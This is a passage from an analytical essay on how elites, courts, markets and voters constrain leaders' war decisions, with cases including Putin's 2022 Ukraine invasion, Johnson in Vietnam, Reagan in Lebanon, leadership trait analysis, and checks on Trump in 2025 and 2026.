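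The result for bosses fits Weeks's argument, but the result for strongmen does not, because strongmen are supposed to be unrestrained. The result for machines is nearly the opposite of what the argument implies. If these results are taken at face value, the division that matters is between civilian and military dictatorships.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The model adjusts only for the time since the last dispute, not for borders, rivals or military strength, and Williams suggests that an analysis of pairs of states might produce a different result. Weeks's data contain fewer than 300 country-years of juntas, which the calculation in the previous section suggests is far too few to show reliably whether juntas restrain hawks. Strongmen and juntas also tend to score high on willingness to use force, so there are few doves to compare with the hawks, and an effect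 would be hard to detect.

Selection could explain the result for machines. A ruling party that wants a more aggressive policy can choose a hawk to carry it out. Hawks would then start more disputes than doves even if the party kept both under tight control.

### The decision to invade Ukraine

Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022 is a clear recent case of a leader avoiding people who might have objected. The Financial Times reported in *How Putin blundered into Ukraine* (2023) that he consulted only a tiny circle. UnHerd's *The inside story on Putin's decision to invade* relays reporting by the Russian journalist Farida Rustamova that the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, was one of a handful who knew beforehand. The invasion surprised the head of foreign intelligence and the mayor of Moscow.

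Dmitry Kozak, the deputy head of Putin's administration, did object. According to Hvylya's *Kozak tried to talk Putin out of war*, Kozak told Putin at a meeting three days before the invasion that it would be a disaster, and kept arguing with him in private afterwards. Even then, Kozak did not know whether Putin planned a limited operation in the Donbas or a full-scale war. Television viewers saw only that Putin asked whether there were other points of view and nobody answered.

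Kozak disagreed with the plan, but he learned of it too late and had no power to block it, so two of the three conditions for a working check were missing. razomua.media's *The Guardian and the CIA* cites a Guardian account that Putin also kept the plan from the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov. These accounts rely heavily on anonymous insiders, who have reason to deny any part in a disastrous decision, but the accounts agree that few people knew.

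According to a Kennan Institute analysis, Soviet leaders discussed the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia collectively in numerous meetings, whereas the closed atmosphere around Putin made decisions worse. The comparison supports Weeks's view that insiders improve a government's judgment of the odds, since Soviet forces met almost no armed resistance and Putin's army failed to take Kyiv. It gives less support to the idea that insiders prevent aggression, because the Soviet leaders still chose to invade.

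An analyst quoted in DW's *Who belongs to Putin's inner circle?* (2022) says that Putin once behaved like the chair of a company who listened to other shareholders, and later like a czar. If so, the same man took a larger gamble after the constraints on him had weakened. But Putin's view of Ukraine and of Western resolve may have changed over the same years, which could also explain the gamble.

In *Erroneous predictions*, the political scientist Kirill Rogov (2022) calls the idea that this was simply "Putin's war" a convenient pretence. He argues that even if a very narrow circle made the decision, that fact is itself the most important diagnosis of the condition of the Russian state. On this reading, the question is how Russia's elite lost the ability to object.

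The two readings can be reconciled. The small number of people consulted is strong evidence that elites could not restrain Putin, but it does not answer Greenstein's second question, whether a different Russian president would have kept the peace. A president who shared the outlook of the few officials who knew might also have invaded, while one who thought like Kozak probably would not have.

Weeks's theory would predict Putin's survival in office. The Kyiv Independent describes an inner circle whose members owe their access to personal ties with Putin. Anyone who moved against him would endanger their own influence. Putin won another presidential term in 2024, and Kozak left the Kremlin in 2025.

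### China under Xi Jinping

Weeks generally classifies China after 1976 as a machine. In the 2016 roundtable, Dan Reiter inferred that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Williams's *Checks and Balances* also cites contemporary China as a non-democracy with many centres of power.

Good evidence supports this view of China before Xi. Party elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Xi's two immediate predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, each handed the party leadership to a successor.

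Xi has since removed much of what supported the classification. China abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. In 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader and filled the party's top committee with allies. By the end of January 2026, the authorities had dismissed or begun investigating five of the six officers who had joined Xi in 2022 on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. By the personalism index's indicators, such as control over military promotions, China has moved a long way towards being a boss regime.

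It could still be called a machine, because the Communist Party remains a large organisation and its Central Committee formally elects the leader. Purges are also ambiguous evidence, since a ruler may purge officers because they can no longer resist him or because they are still able to. Khrushchev defeated his main rivals in 1957 and dismissed his defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, later that year. He must have looked secure to outsiders, but his colleagues removed him seven years later.

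China has fought deadly border clashes but no full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. This record does not show whether its leaders were constrained, since it might reflect either colleagues holding back a bold leader or the caution of a leader nobody could stop. If Xi is cautious about war, the loss of constraints could remain invisible until his judgment changed or a bolder successor inherited his powers.

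Even if China is still a machine, the average record of machines is a poor guide to its behaviour. Communist states account for more than 60 percent of the machine country-years in Weeks's data, but Weisiger's preliminary analysis suggests that the peaceful record comes mainly from non-communist machines, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party. Reiter's reassurance about Taiwan therefore relies on an old classification of China and on evidence from countries quite unlike it. It would be safer to assume that Xi's colleagues could delay or complicate a decision to attack, but probably could not punish him for making it.

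## Elites as the main check on democratic leaders in war decisions

Researchers have mostly treated voters as the check on democratic leaders, whereas in autocracies they look for insiders who could punish the leader. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that rulers who lose nothing in a war will start one lightly, and that citizens, who fight and pay taxes, will be more careful if they have a say. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, sets out the modern version of this argument. A president may not suffer personally in a war but can lose office over one that goes badly, and elections make removal easier than in a dictatorship.

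### What voters would have to do

The argument assumes that voters know roughly what the government is doing, that they care enough for it to affect their vote, and that they can punish the leader in time to matter. Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist at Columbia University, casts doubt on all three assumptions in *The Insiders' Game* (2024), a book about how American presidents decide on war.

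Voters know little about the wars their country is fighting. *Shaping National Security Decisions*, Karlin's (2026) review of the book, highlights a survey in which only 8 percent of respondents knew how many combat troops the United States had in Iraq in 2012. *Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy* (Saunders 2022) treats such inattention as rational because busy people cannot follow every issue. It also cites experiments in the United States and Israel in which people preferred candidates whose foreign policy was closer to their own. So voters can care about foreign policy, but the experimenters told participants where each candidate stood, which real voters might never find out.

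Voters also punish leaders inconsistently. At a Brookings panel on the book, transcribed as *The Insiders' Game* (2024), Saunders mentioned Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush, who both lost elections soon after winning wars. Another panellist, Michael O'Hanlon, was still surprised that George W. Bush won re-election in 2004 after eighteen bad months in Iraq. Voters do sometimes turn on a wartime president, as they did on Harry Truman during the Korean War, but by then the war has begun.

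Schultz tested the argument indirectly. If domestic politics discourages democratic leaders from going to war, countries threatened by a democracy have reason to suspect a bluff and should resist more often. But in militarized disputes between 1816 and 1980, targets were less likely to respond with force when the threat came from a democracy. The difference was about as large as that between a threat from a minor power and one from a major power. Schultz's preferred explanation is that open politics makes democratic threats more believable, since an opposition party could expose a bluff. Another explanation is that democracies might choose to threaten countries that are unlikely to fight back, although a partial test found no evidence of this.

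This result counts against the idea that voters, or anyone else, generally deter democratic leaders from war. A theory of elite constraint therefore has to explain why elites so often fail to stop wars.

### How presidents buy support

Elite constraint is the limit that legislators, senior advisers and military officers, rather than voters, place on a leader. Saunders argues that it is the main check on democratic leaders' decisions about war. The theory starts from the finding that an uninformed public takes its cues from elites. *War and the Inner Circle* (Saunders 2015) gave an early version of it.

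Insiders can hurt a president in two ways. They can use up resources, for instance by tying up Congress in a fight over a war when the president wants it to pass a health bill. They can also release damaging information by resigning, leaking or testifying. Saunders compares this to pulling a fire alarm, because voters who normally ignore foreign policy start to pay attention when people they trust say something has gone wrong.

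The three groups want different things. Legislators want to keep their seats and pass their own bills, and some want to be president. Advisers want to advance policies they believe in and protect their careers. Officers want a clear mission and enough troops to carry it out, so they may resist a vague operation at first but ask for more forces once it begins.

A president can bargain with elites individually, which is impossible with millions of voters. Some of the president's concessions are on policy. When Barack Obama reviewed the war in Afghanistan in 2009, his view was closer to Vice President Joe Biden's plan for a small counterterrorism force than to the large campaign the military wanted. He agreed to send 30,000 more troops but also announced when they would start to leave. In return, he told his senior advisers to object then or give the plan their "wholehearted support".

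Other concessions involve jobs. In a 2024 Democracy Paradox interview, *The Last Episode*, Saunders describes how the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg got John Foster Dulles a post in Truman's State Department. Dulles had attacked Truman's foreign policy while running for the Senate, so his presence would give that policy Republican backing. He held out for an impressive title. Presidents also appoint troublesome critics as ambassadors to get them out of the way.

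The cheapest concessions are often procedural, such as asking Congress or the United Nations for approval, as George W. Bush did before invading Iraq.

If these deals hold, nobody raises the alarm, and a president can start or prolong a war that much of the public dislikes. If they break down, a president may have to end a war that voters would have tolerated. Saunders argues that many of the insiders who endorse a war have serious doubts about it, and that the apparent consensus comes from bargaining. She therefore disagrees with critics who think the United States goes to war because everyone in Washington likes military solutions.

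### Why doves pay more than hawks

Saunders expects this bargaining to favour the use of force because dovish presidents must concede more than hawkish ones to win support from people who would not normally agree with them. A dovish president who wants to stay out of a war is most convincing if a well-known hawk agrees. Saunders's example is John Bolton, a former national security adviser with a long record of supporting military action, who would want a great deal in return for opposing a war. A hawkish president who wants to fight needs the support of a few doubters, who will often settle for a vote in Congress or a trip to the United Nations, neither of which changes the policy much.

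Doves also have more to lose in domestic policy. In Saunders's account, Democratic presidents usually take office with large domestic programmes and see a foreign crisis as a distraction. Many conclude that a small war will protect them from the charge of weakness and let them get on with their agenda. They also tend to appoint hawks to look tough, and then have to take those hawks' views into account. Democratic presidents have several times chosen a Republican as defense secretary, while no Republican president has chosen a Democrat.

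Saunders names four outcomes, depending on whether presidents follow their own inclinations.

| President | Follows own inclination | Acts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove's choice (Biden leaving Afghanistan in 2021) | Dove's curse (Johnson in Vietnam) |
| Hawk | Hawk's misadventure (Reagan in Lebanon) | Hawk's advantage (Nixon's opening to China) |

The country fights in two outcomes, the dove's curse and the hawk's misadventure. Doves can avoid the curse if they accept the consequences, as Biden did, so the theory predicts only a tendency.

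The asymmetry comes from the reputations and priorities of the two American parties, not just from the need for endorsements. A dove who supports a war is as surprising as a hawk who opposes one, and could in principle demand as much in return. Saunders cites a long-running Gallup question about which party people trust more on military threats and terrorism. The Democrats have drawn level once or twice but have never led.

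### Vietnam, 1964–65

Lyndon Johnson did not want a war in Vietnam. In May 1964 he told his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that he did not think it was worth fighting for, but did not think the United States could get out. He wanted to pass the Great Society, a programme of laws on health care, education, poverty and civil rights. Johnson remembered Republicans blaming Truman for "losing" China to the communists in 1949, and he feared that losing South Vietnam would wreck his standing in Congress.

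Johnson first secured the support of people who could have accused him of weakness. In the summer of 1964 he made General Maxwell Taylor, the country's top military officer, ambassador in Saigon. A year later he gave the post back to Henry Cabot Lodge, Taylor's predecessor and a prominent Republican. In August 1964, after reports of attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, Johnson asked Congress to authorise force. Senator William Fulbright, who later became a leading critic of the war, steered the resolution through the Senate and assured doubtful colleagues that Johnson did not want a wider conflict. Only two senators and no House members voted against it.

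Johnson then won a landslide in November against Barry Goldwater, whom he had portrayed as the more dangerous candidate. In February 1965 his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, advised him that this victory made 1965 politically the safest year to leave Vietnam. Johnson responded by excluding Humphrey from meetings on the war.

Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March and sent the first combat troops. In June General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, asked for enough soldiers to bring the total to about 175,000. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued for withdrawal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted heavier bombing and a call-up of the reserves. Johnson gave the military many of the troops it asked for but refused to call up the reserves, which would have set off a public debate and threatened his domestic bills.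 He announced the troop increase on 28 July and two days later signed the law creating Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people.

Hawks inside and outside the administration kept telling Johnson that he was not doing enough, and the small war grew. The United States had about 23,000 military personnel in South Vietnam at the end of 1964, about 184,000 a year later and more than 500,000 by 1968. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts concluded in a well-known book on the war that presidents sent enough troops to avoid losing but too few to win. Saunders accepts this but thinks it mainly describes Democratic presidents.

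Vietnam is good evidence that voters did not force Johnson to fight, since they had just elected him on a promise of restraint. It is weaker evidence that elites forced him to. Humphrey and Ball wanted to avoid a larger war, and so did Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate. A different president might have built a coalition around them. Saunders's theory implies that this would have done Johnson more political harm than escalation did, because he also needed the generals and some hawks in Congress to stay quiet. But Johnson never tried it, and his dread of looking weak may have led him to overestimate the harm. To the extent that it did, his temperament also affected policy.

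### Lebanon, 1982–84

Ronald Reagan sent Marines to Beirut in August 1982 as part of a multinational force that supervised the departure of Palestinian fighters. The Marines left after a few weeks, but he sent them back in September, after a massacre in Palestinian refugee camps, to support a weak Lebanese government. He told Congress that the mission would be brief.

Reagan, Secretary of State George Shultz and the National Security Council staff wanted to do more for the Lebanese government. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs preferred to train and equip the Lebanese army, and pressed for tight limits on when the Marines could fire. The Senate Republican leader, Howard Baker, was also sceptical. Reagan had less trouble with the Democrats. House Speaker Tip O'Neill long backed him, and in autumn 1983 Congress authorised the Marines to stay for another eighteen months.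 This fits Saunders's claim that hawks can win over doubters with few concessions.

In September 1983, American warships began firing in support of the Lebanese army. Reagan wrote in his diary that this still counted as defence, but the other armed groups believed the United States had taken a side. Within weeks, a bomb at the Marine barracks killed 241 American service members.

Reagan still wanted to stay in Lebanon after the bombing, and Saunders describes the public as fairly permissive even then. The pressure to leave came from within his administration. According to Karlin, Weinberger apparently failed to carry out Reagan's orders to expand the use of force, and Joint Chiefs chairman General John Vessey did not support those orders either. White House chief of staff James Baker and others then persuaded Reagan that Lebanon would become a political liability, and he announced the withdrawal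 in February 1984.

Karlin, who served under six defense secretaries, thinks the military's caution helped the United States cut its losses, even though the Lebanese army fell apart when the Marines left. Karlin also worries, with reason, about how Weinberger acted, because a defense secretary who ignores a president's order to fight could also ignore an order to hold back.

The officers' role here is the opposite of what Weeks's theory of autocracies would suggest, since in that theory soldiers are readier than civilians to use force. In Lebanon, the diplomats wanted a larger military role, while the military wanted a smaller one. The military's opposition limited what the Marines did in Beirut and eventually led to their withdrawal, but it did not prevent their deployment.

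### Whether elites only anticipate voters

Insiders may have power over a president only because voters back them. A senator who calls a Democratic president weak does little harm unless some voters dislike weakness. In this view, elites just predict what the public will punish, and Kant was broadly right that the public restrains leaders from war.

The Lebanon case supports both the view that elites constrain presidents and the view that voters do. Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs opposed the mission from the start for military reasons, when the public was tolerant of it. But James Baker's argument, made in an election year, was about politics. Saunders argues, without claiming that the public is irrelevant, that insiders have aims of their own and decide when to alert voters, and that presidents can offer them something in return for their silence.

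E. J. Dionne made a similar point at the Brookings panel, suggesting that voters give elites a lot of room until those elites make a mess. He also noted that Vietnam became a mass public argument after 1967. By then Johnson had been escalating for more than two years. Voters can ultimately penalize leaders for a war and still have little influence on the decision to start it.

Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) gives voters a larger role. Voters know less than leaders about foreign affairs, so they are more likely to trust a peace deal if a hawk proposes it. Hawks should not have this advantage where leaders do not face elections, so doves such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat were free to make peace. Goldfien expects the same even in autocracies where senior officials can punish the leader, because those officials know enough to judge a deal for themselves.

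If Goldfien is right, American doves are at a disadvantage mainly because voters are poorly informed, and insiders merely exploit this. The evidence comes from two successful cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, so it cannot show how often autocratic doves tried to make peace and failed.

Public opinion may also be more hawkish than Kant assumed. Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute told the panel that the public often pushes for war, and that force is sometimes the best available option. Saunders agreed that presidents sometimes have to work around a belligerent public. This complicates her account of the bias, because a dove who gives in to hawkish insiders may also be giving voters what they want. Surveys are unlikely to settle which group a leader is responding to, because elites and the public differ less than one might expect, according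 to an analysis of many studies cited in Saunders's 2022 article.

### Cases that do not fit

Mathew Burrows, a former CIA analyst who reviewed the book alongside Karlin in the *Texas National Security Review*, thinks it neglects the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. John F. Kennedy was a Democrat with domestic ambitions and a reputation to protect. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, urged him to bomb the Soviet missile sites. Kennedy instead chose a naval blockade and a secret deal to remove American missiles from Turkey.

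The Cuban missile crisis shows that hawkish insiders do not always win, but the way Kennedy avoided war fits the theory rather well. He told congressional leaders about his plan only after he had decided on it, and he hid the missile deal because he feared the reaction. Burrows himself thinks a larger role for Congress might have made the deal harder to reach.

Burrows also asks why Obama gave in on Afghanistan when his party controlled both houses of Congress and did not need Republican votes for health care. Saunders answers that Obama wanted to keep his team together, especially Robert Gates, the defense secretary he had inherited from Bush. Burrows suspects a deep-seated need among Democratic doves to look tough. A simpler explanation is that Obama could not risk a quarrel with any Democratic senator, because the health bill needed all their votes, including those of several hawks. The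 bill passed the Senate on 24 December 2009, a little over three weeks after he announced the troop increase.

The pattern may be fading in the United States. In 2024 a Democratic president pressed for military aid to Ukraine while many Republicans opposed it, and politicians of both parties now compete to be tough on China. Polarisation may also have made restraint less politically damaging for Democrats. Biden's approval ratings fell after he left Afghanistan, but Congress passed his main climate and health law a year later without a single Republican vote. If the other party will oppose a president's bills whatever happens abroad, the president can't win its votes by fighting a small war.

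It is even less clear whether the theory applies to other countries, a question Saunders told Democracy Paradox she had wrestled with throughout the project. Elite bargaining should be common in democracies, because every democratic leader has a busy public and depends on ministers and generals. The hawkish bias is harder to generalize because it depends on party reputations. Leaders in parliamentary systems also bargain with different people. A German chancellor has to satisfy coalition partners, who can bring down the government, whereas an American president can dismiss a cabinet member and stay in office.

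### A check with a bias

A check that favours force can still reduce the influence of a leader's character, as with Argentina's junta. Suppose that, left alone, a hawkish president would use force in 60 percent of crises and a dovish one in 20 percent. Insiders stop a tenth of the wars the hawk wants and push the dove into a quarter of the wars the dove would rather avoid. The hawk then uses force in 54 percent of crises and the dove in 40 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 14. These numbers are invented, but they follow the direction of Saunders's argument.

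| | No insiders | Insiders with a hawkish bias |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish president | 60% | 54% |
| Dovish president | 20% | 40% |
| Gap between them | 40 points | 14 points |
| Average, if each type is equally common | 40% | 47% |

These insiders make the president's character matter much less. But they do so mostly by making the dove more likely to fight, so the country goes to war more often than it would with no check at all. Constraints here pull leaders towards war, rather than towards the average as in the model from the first section.

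This changes how to read Williams's finding that a leader's hawkishness made little or no difference to whether a democracy started a dispute. Institutions could produce this result either by holding back hawks or by pushing doves into disputes. Democracies started relatively few disputes, which suggests that most of them do not push doves strongly. The United States could still be an exception, but a general index of constraint would not reveal it, because such an index measures how much power a legislature has, not whether it favors using force.

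A useful check would also distinguish good gambles from bad ones. If Schake is right that force is sometimes the best option, pushing a reluctant president into war will sometimes help the country. But Saunders finds that presidents have often entered or continued wars they did not expect to win. In those cases, the bargaining overrode their judgment of the odds as well as any preference for peace.

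Elites also need time to check a leader. Insiders could turn against Reagan's mission in Lebanon because it lasted a year and a half and they could see it failing. If Kennedy had bombed Cuba in 1962 and the Soviet Union had retaliated, his critics might have had no chance to change his mind.

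## Leaders who respect, challenge or weaken constraints

Insiders, legislators and judges restrain a leader's decision only if the leader takes notice of them. A prime minister who hears that parliament will object to a plan may drop it or look for a way to act without parliament. Political psychologists call leaders who respond in the first way constraint respecters and those who respond in the second way constraint challengers. If this difference is lasting, the same constitution restrains some leaders more than others, and some leaders will weaken it.

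*Who Leads Matters* (Hermann, Preston and colleagues, 2001) describes respecters as leaders who find out where others stand before they act. They move in small steps and rarely launch a war or a peace initiative unless someone pushes them. Challengers start from their own goals and treat constraints as obstacles. They choose associates who share those goals and try to bring policymaking under their own control.

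Leaders who challenge constraints do not necessarily like risk. Hermann and colleagues count Hafez al-Assad, Syria's ruler until 2000, as a challenger, but he wanted to reach his goals with as little risk as possible and sized up his opponents before each move. Leaders who respect constraints can also end up at war, but they are more likely to be led into it than to press for it. Saunders argues that Washington's insiders lean towards force. If so, a president who respects constraints may give in to the hawks.

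### Scoring a leader's speech

The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed leadership trait analysis because few heads of government would agree to take a personality test. The method infers seven traits from what leaders say in interviews and press conferences. It assumes that the way people habitually talk reflects the way they think.

| Trait | What the coder counts |
|---|---|
| Belief in one's control over events | Verbs in which the speaker or the speaker's group plans or starts an action |
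| Need for power | Verbs in which they try to gain or keep influence over others |
| Self-confidence | Uses of "I", "me" and "my" in which the speaker initiates something, has authority or receives praise |
| Conceptual complexity | Qualifying words such as "possibly", compared with absolute ones such as "certainly" |
| Task focus | Words about getting things done, compared with words about people's feelings and relationships |
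| Distrust of others | References to outsiders that express doubt or suspicion |
| In-group bias | References to the speaker's own group that stress its merits, strength or separate identity |

The first two traits, belief in one's ability to control events and need for power, identify leaders who challenge constraints. Leaders who believe they can control events do not accept that an obstacle is fixed, and those with a high need for power want influence over the people in their way. In Hermann's scheme, a leader who scores high only on belief in control will challenge limits openly but handle people clumsily, while one who scores high only on need for power prefers to work behind the scenes. A leader who scores low on both respects constraints.

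Suppose a president gives this invented answer in an interview:

> The assembly debated this for a month. Last night I wrote the plan myself. We will close the strait on Friday, and we will search every ship. Their president complained, and I warned him. Prices may rise. Lawyers worry. My ministers know the risks, and it will probably work.

The answer has ten main verbs. In four of them (wrote, close, search, warned) the president or the government starts an action, so the president scores 40 percent on belief in control. Three of those four (close, search, warned) are also attempts to influence others, so the president scores 30 percent on need for power. To interpret these scores, the coder has to compare them with those of other leaders. Suppose the other leaders average 35 percent for control and 26 percent for power, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The president is then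 above average on both, and looks like a challenger.

One doubtful verb could overturn that. If the coder decides that "warned" only meant passing on information, the score for need for power drops to 20 percent, which is below average. With ten verbs, the control score has a standard error of about 15 points from chance alone. Hermann recommends using at least fifty answers of a hundred words or more. If these contain about 700 verbs, the standard error falls below 2 points.

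### Speechwriters, translators and posture

Some errors remain even with more text. Speechwriters choose the verbs in a prepared address, so Hermann prefers spontaneous answers. But politicians rehearse answers too, and some dictators almost never take unscripted questions.

Translation affects some trait scores more than others. Spanish and Japanese speakers often leave out "I", so the self-confidence score depends on how often the translator adds it. An interpreter who turns "we will close the strait" into "the strait will be closed" leaves out who is acting, which may lower the score for belief in control.

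Public posture is the most serious problem for studies of conflict, because a leader who wants to frighten an enemy will talk about control and force regardless of temperament. If researchers score interviews from the weeks before an attack, they may be measuring the decision they want to explain. Interviews from before the crisis, or on unrelated subjects, are safer. Posture may also differ between regimes. Democratic politicians gain by sounding consultative, so some who appear to respect constraints may only have learned to talk that way.

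### Keller's two crisis studies

Democracies rarely fight each other, but most studies find that they are not especially peaceful towards other states. Jonathan Keller addressed this puzzle in *Leadership Style, Regime Type, and Foreign Policy Crisis Behavior* (2005). He argued that earlier research on democratic leaders had mixed together respecters, who internalize domestic limits, and challengers, who see those limits as obstacles to overcome.

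The study compared how states responded to 154 foreign policy crises under each combination of leader and regime. Democracies led by respecters were extraordinarily peaceful, while democracies led by challengers and autocracies under either type of leader were more aggressive.

Weber's argument implies the reverse, that a leader's character matters most where institutions are weak. The difference arises because this trait is a response to constraint. Suppose any unconstrained leader would use force in 40 percent of crises, and a legislature can dissuade a respecter in half of those cases but has no influence on a challenger. In a democracy, the respecter uses force in 20 percent of crises and the challenger in 40 percent. In an autocracy, both use it in 40 percent, because no legislature can dissuade the respecter. Institutions may therefore weaken the effect of ability or hawkishness and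 still make a leader's attitude to institutions matter more.

Keller emphasises how much respecters in democracies differ from all other leaders, which fits the argument about constraint better than the alternative reading that challengers are just belligerent. That reading is more plausible because coders count threats and forceful acts as signs of a need for power, but it implies that challengers should also be more aggressive than respecters in autocracies.

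The sample is small for such a fine comparison. If the 154 crises were split evenly into four groups, each would contain about 38. With force used in about half of crises, the gap between respecters and challengers would have to differ between regimes by about 32 percentage points to be statistically significant. Crises under the same leader are also not independent. The study includes only crises that occurred, so it misses any that respecters avoided.

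Keller's other 2005 article is a case study of John F. Kennedy, whom he classed as a respecter, and Ronald Reagan, whom he classed as a challenger. Keller found that Kennedy took likely domestic opposition into account when making decisions in a crisis, whereas Reagan was much less affected by it. Reagan's invasion of Grenada in October 1983 is consistent with this, since he briefed congressional leaders only the evening before.

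The contrast is less clear in the cases from the previous section. Kennedy took the constraint seriously, but he evaded it by hiding the missile deal. In Lebanon, Reagan's own officials stopped him, so even a leader who challenges every constraint may still be held back by some of them.

### Later tests on American presidents

American presidents provide a useful test because their formal powers differ little. In a 2012 article, Keller and Dennis Foster found that presidents who strongly believed they could control events were more likely to use force abroad to distract people from trouble at home, a practice known as the diversionary use of force. This fits Hermann and colleagues' expectation that challengers will use a foreign enemy to weaken domestic opposition.

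Later work applies similar ideas to other decisions. Keller, Foster and Grant (2019), in *Presidential Risk Propensity and Intervention in Interstate Conflicts*, ask whether a president's appetite for risk helps explain intervention in other countries' wars. That question is closer to national risk-taking than the distinction between respecters and challengers is. Keller, Yang and James (2022), in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, relate presidential leadership to the outcomes of crises.

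Studies of one country cannot show how institutions change the effect of a trait, because the institutions hardly vary. They also cover few leaders. Only nine people were US president between 1953 and 2000, so differences in their use of force that seem to come from a trait could instead come from party or the stage of the Cold War. Scoring each president every year provides more observations, but the changes from year to year may reflect how presidents present themselves rather than changes in their traits.

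Christensen's (2017) dissertation, *Capsizing the Constitution*, instead treats the expansion of presidential power as the outcome. It combines the leadership traits of four modern presidents with crisis and divided government to predict how each would expand that power. Four presidents are enough to develop this framework but too few to test it. The question is still worth studying because a leader who expands presidential power also changes the constraints on later decisions.

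### Default constraint and room for manoeuvre

Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders (2020) develop this idea into a general theory in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*. They argue that institutions give each government a default level of constraint by its domestic audiences, usually higher in a democracy, and that leaders have some room to move above or below it. For example, a president can act in secret to escape scrutiny, and a dictator can let nationalist protests grow so that backing down would be dangerous and foreign governments take the dictator's threats more seriously.

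Suppose a democracy has a default C of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its leader can move it between 0.5 and 0.9, while an autocracy has a default of 0.2 and a range from 0.1 to 0.6. With these invented numbers, a democrat who evades constraint (0.5) can be less constrained at a given moment than an autocrat who invites it (0.6). The regimes still differ, because moving far from the default is risky for the leader. A democratic leader may lose office if caught in a secret operation, and a dictator who permits protests may lose control of them.

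This theory complicates the use of a country's yearly constraint score, which may describe the default level of constraint well but miss how constrained a leader was during a particular decision. It also makes it crucial to know how difficult or risky it is for leaders to evade constraints. If evasion becomes easier or less risky, leaders can drift further from what the constitution was meant to ensure, even if the constitution stays the same.

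### The argument that US foreign policy has become personalist

In *The Unconstrained Future of World Order*, Hyde and Saunders (2025) argue that this has happened in the United States, and that the country now in effect has the foreign policy of a personalist regime. They attribute the change to three trends that began before Donald Trump took office.

The first is the fragmentation of information. When most Americans watched the same few television channels, even people with little interest in politics saw some news about their government. Cable television let them avoid the news, social media let politicians address narrow groups of supporters, and local newspapers declined. A president can now do something unpopular and expect that many voters will never hear about it or will hear only a favourable version.

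Polarisation also reduces the penalty among voters who do hear. Supporters stick with their own party's president whatever happens, and legislators of that party have little reason to challenge someone their voters admire. The two trends reinforce each other but are separate, because even a perfectly informed partisan may refuse to punish the president.

The third trend is the growth of security powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress gave presidents broad authority to use force and conduct surveillance, and both Congress and the courts were reluctant to take it back. Barack Obama campaigned against this expansion of presidential power, but then used the expanded powers for drone strikes. Hyde and Saunders add that the Senate's failure to convict Trump in 2021 and the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity made it harder to punish a president, and that having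 loyal advisers in his second term removed another check on Trump.

The Obama example shows the difference between how much freedom a president has and how much of it the president uses. Under this theory, a respecter who followed Trump might consult Congress and take fewer risks even if no institution had recovered. American policy would then vary more from one president to the next, a leader effect that constraints are supposed to reduce.

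### Checks on the presidency in 2025 and 2026

The Supreme Court provides the clearest evidence against the strongest version of the argument. In February 2026 it struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed by declaring a national emergency. Popli (2026), in *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*, reports that the vote was 6 to 3 and cut across ideological lines. The tariffs were central to his economic policy and a main tool of his diplomacy, and courts in a personalist regime do not usually strike down policies that important to the ruler.

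After the ruling, Trump behaved as a constraint challenger would. By July his administration had found several new legal routes to tariffs (Kurtzleben, 2026, *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat*). The ruling still mattered, because a check that forces a leader to use a slower or narrower power is still a constraint. Other trade laws have their own limits. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, for example, allows a tariff of at most 15 percent, for 150 days unless Congress extends it.

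The Court's record was mixed in other areas. CBS News' *How the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's agenda* says the term's decisions cemented Trump's authority over large parts of the government but dealt him significant setbacks elsewhere. Talking Points Memo's *The Supreme Court Let Trump Do Pretty Much Everything He Wanted* is more critical and describes money as the one major exception.

Congress did less to constrain Trump. After he bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Senate rejected a resolution to restrict further action by 53 to 47. The Senate voted in October to end several of his tariffs, but the House did not take up the measures that year. The defence law Congress passed in December was a firmer check, since it restricted cuts to American forces in Europe and South Korea.

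Financial markets reacted faster than either branch. Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025. Share prices fell by about 12 percent in four trading days, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and on 9 April he suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days. Investors had no veto and no common plan, so most indices of constraint would not count them. But investors respond only to decisions that threaten profits, so a limited airstrike may hardly move share prices even if it carries a small risk of a terrible war.

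Elections constrained Trump somewhat, although the Constitution bars him from being elected president again. Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025 after campaigns about the cost of living, and within two weeks Trump cut tariffs on beef, coffee and other foods. The congressional elections of November 2026 could restrain earlier decisions only through his party's fear of losing, and the Congress they produced first meets in January 2027.

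On this evidence, calling US foreign policy personalist is an exaggeration for trade, where judges, investors and voters all changed what Trump did. It is more accurate for the use of force, where the closest Congress came to checking him was a resolution on Iran that failed after the US had already bombed the country. But presidents had this freedom before Trump's second term. Obama bombed Libya for months in 2011 without authorisation from Congress. The failed Iran vote is therefore clearer evidence that constraints are weak than that they have recently weakened. Presidents may now be less likely to be punished afterwards, but this is hard to observe until a gamble goes badly wrong.

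### When the trait changes the constraint

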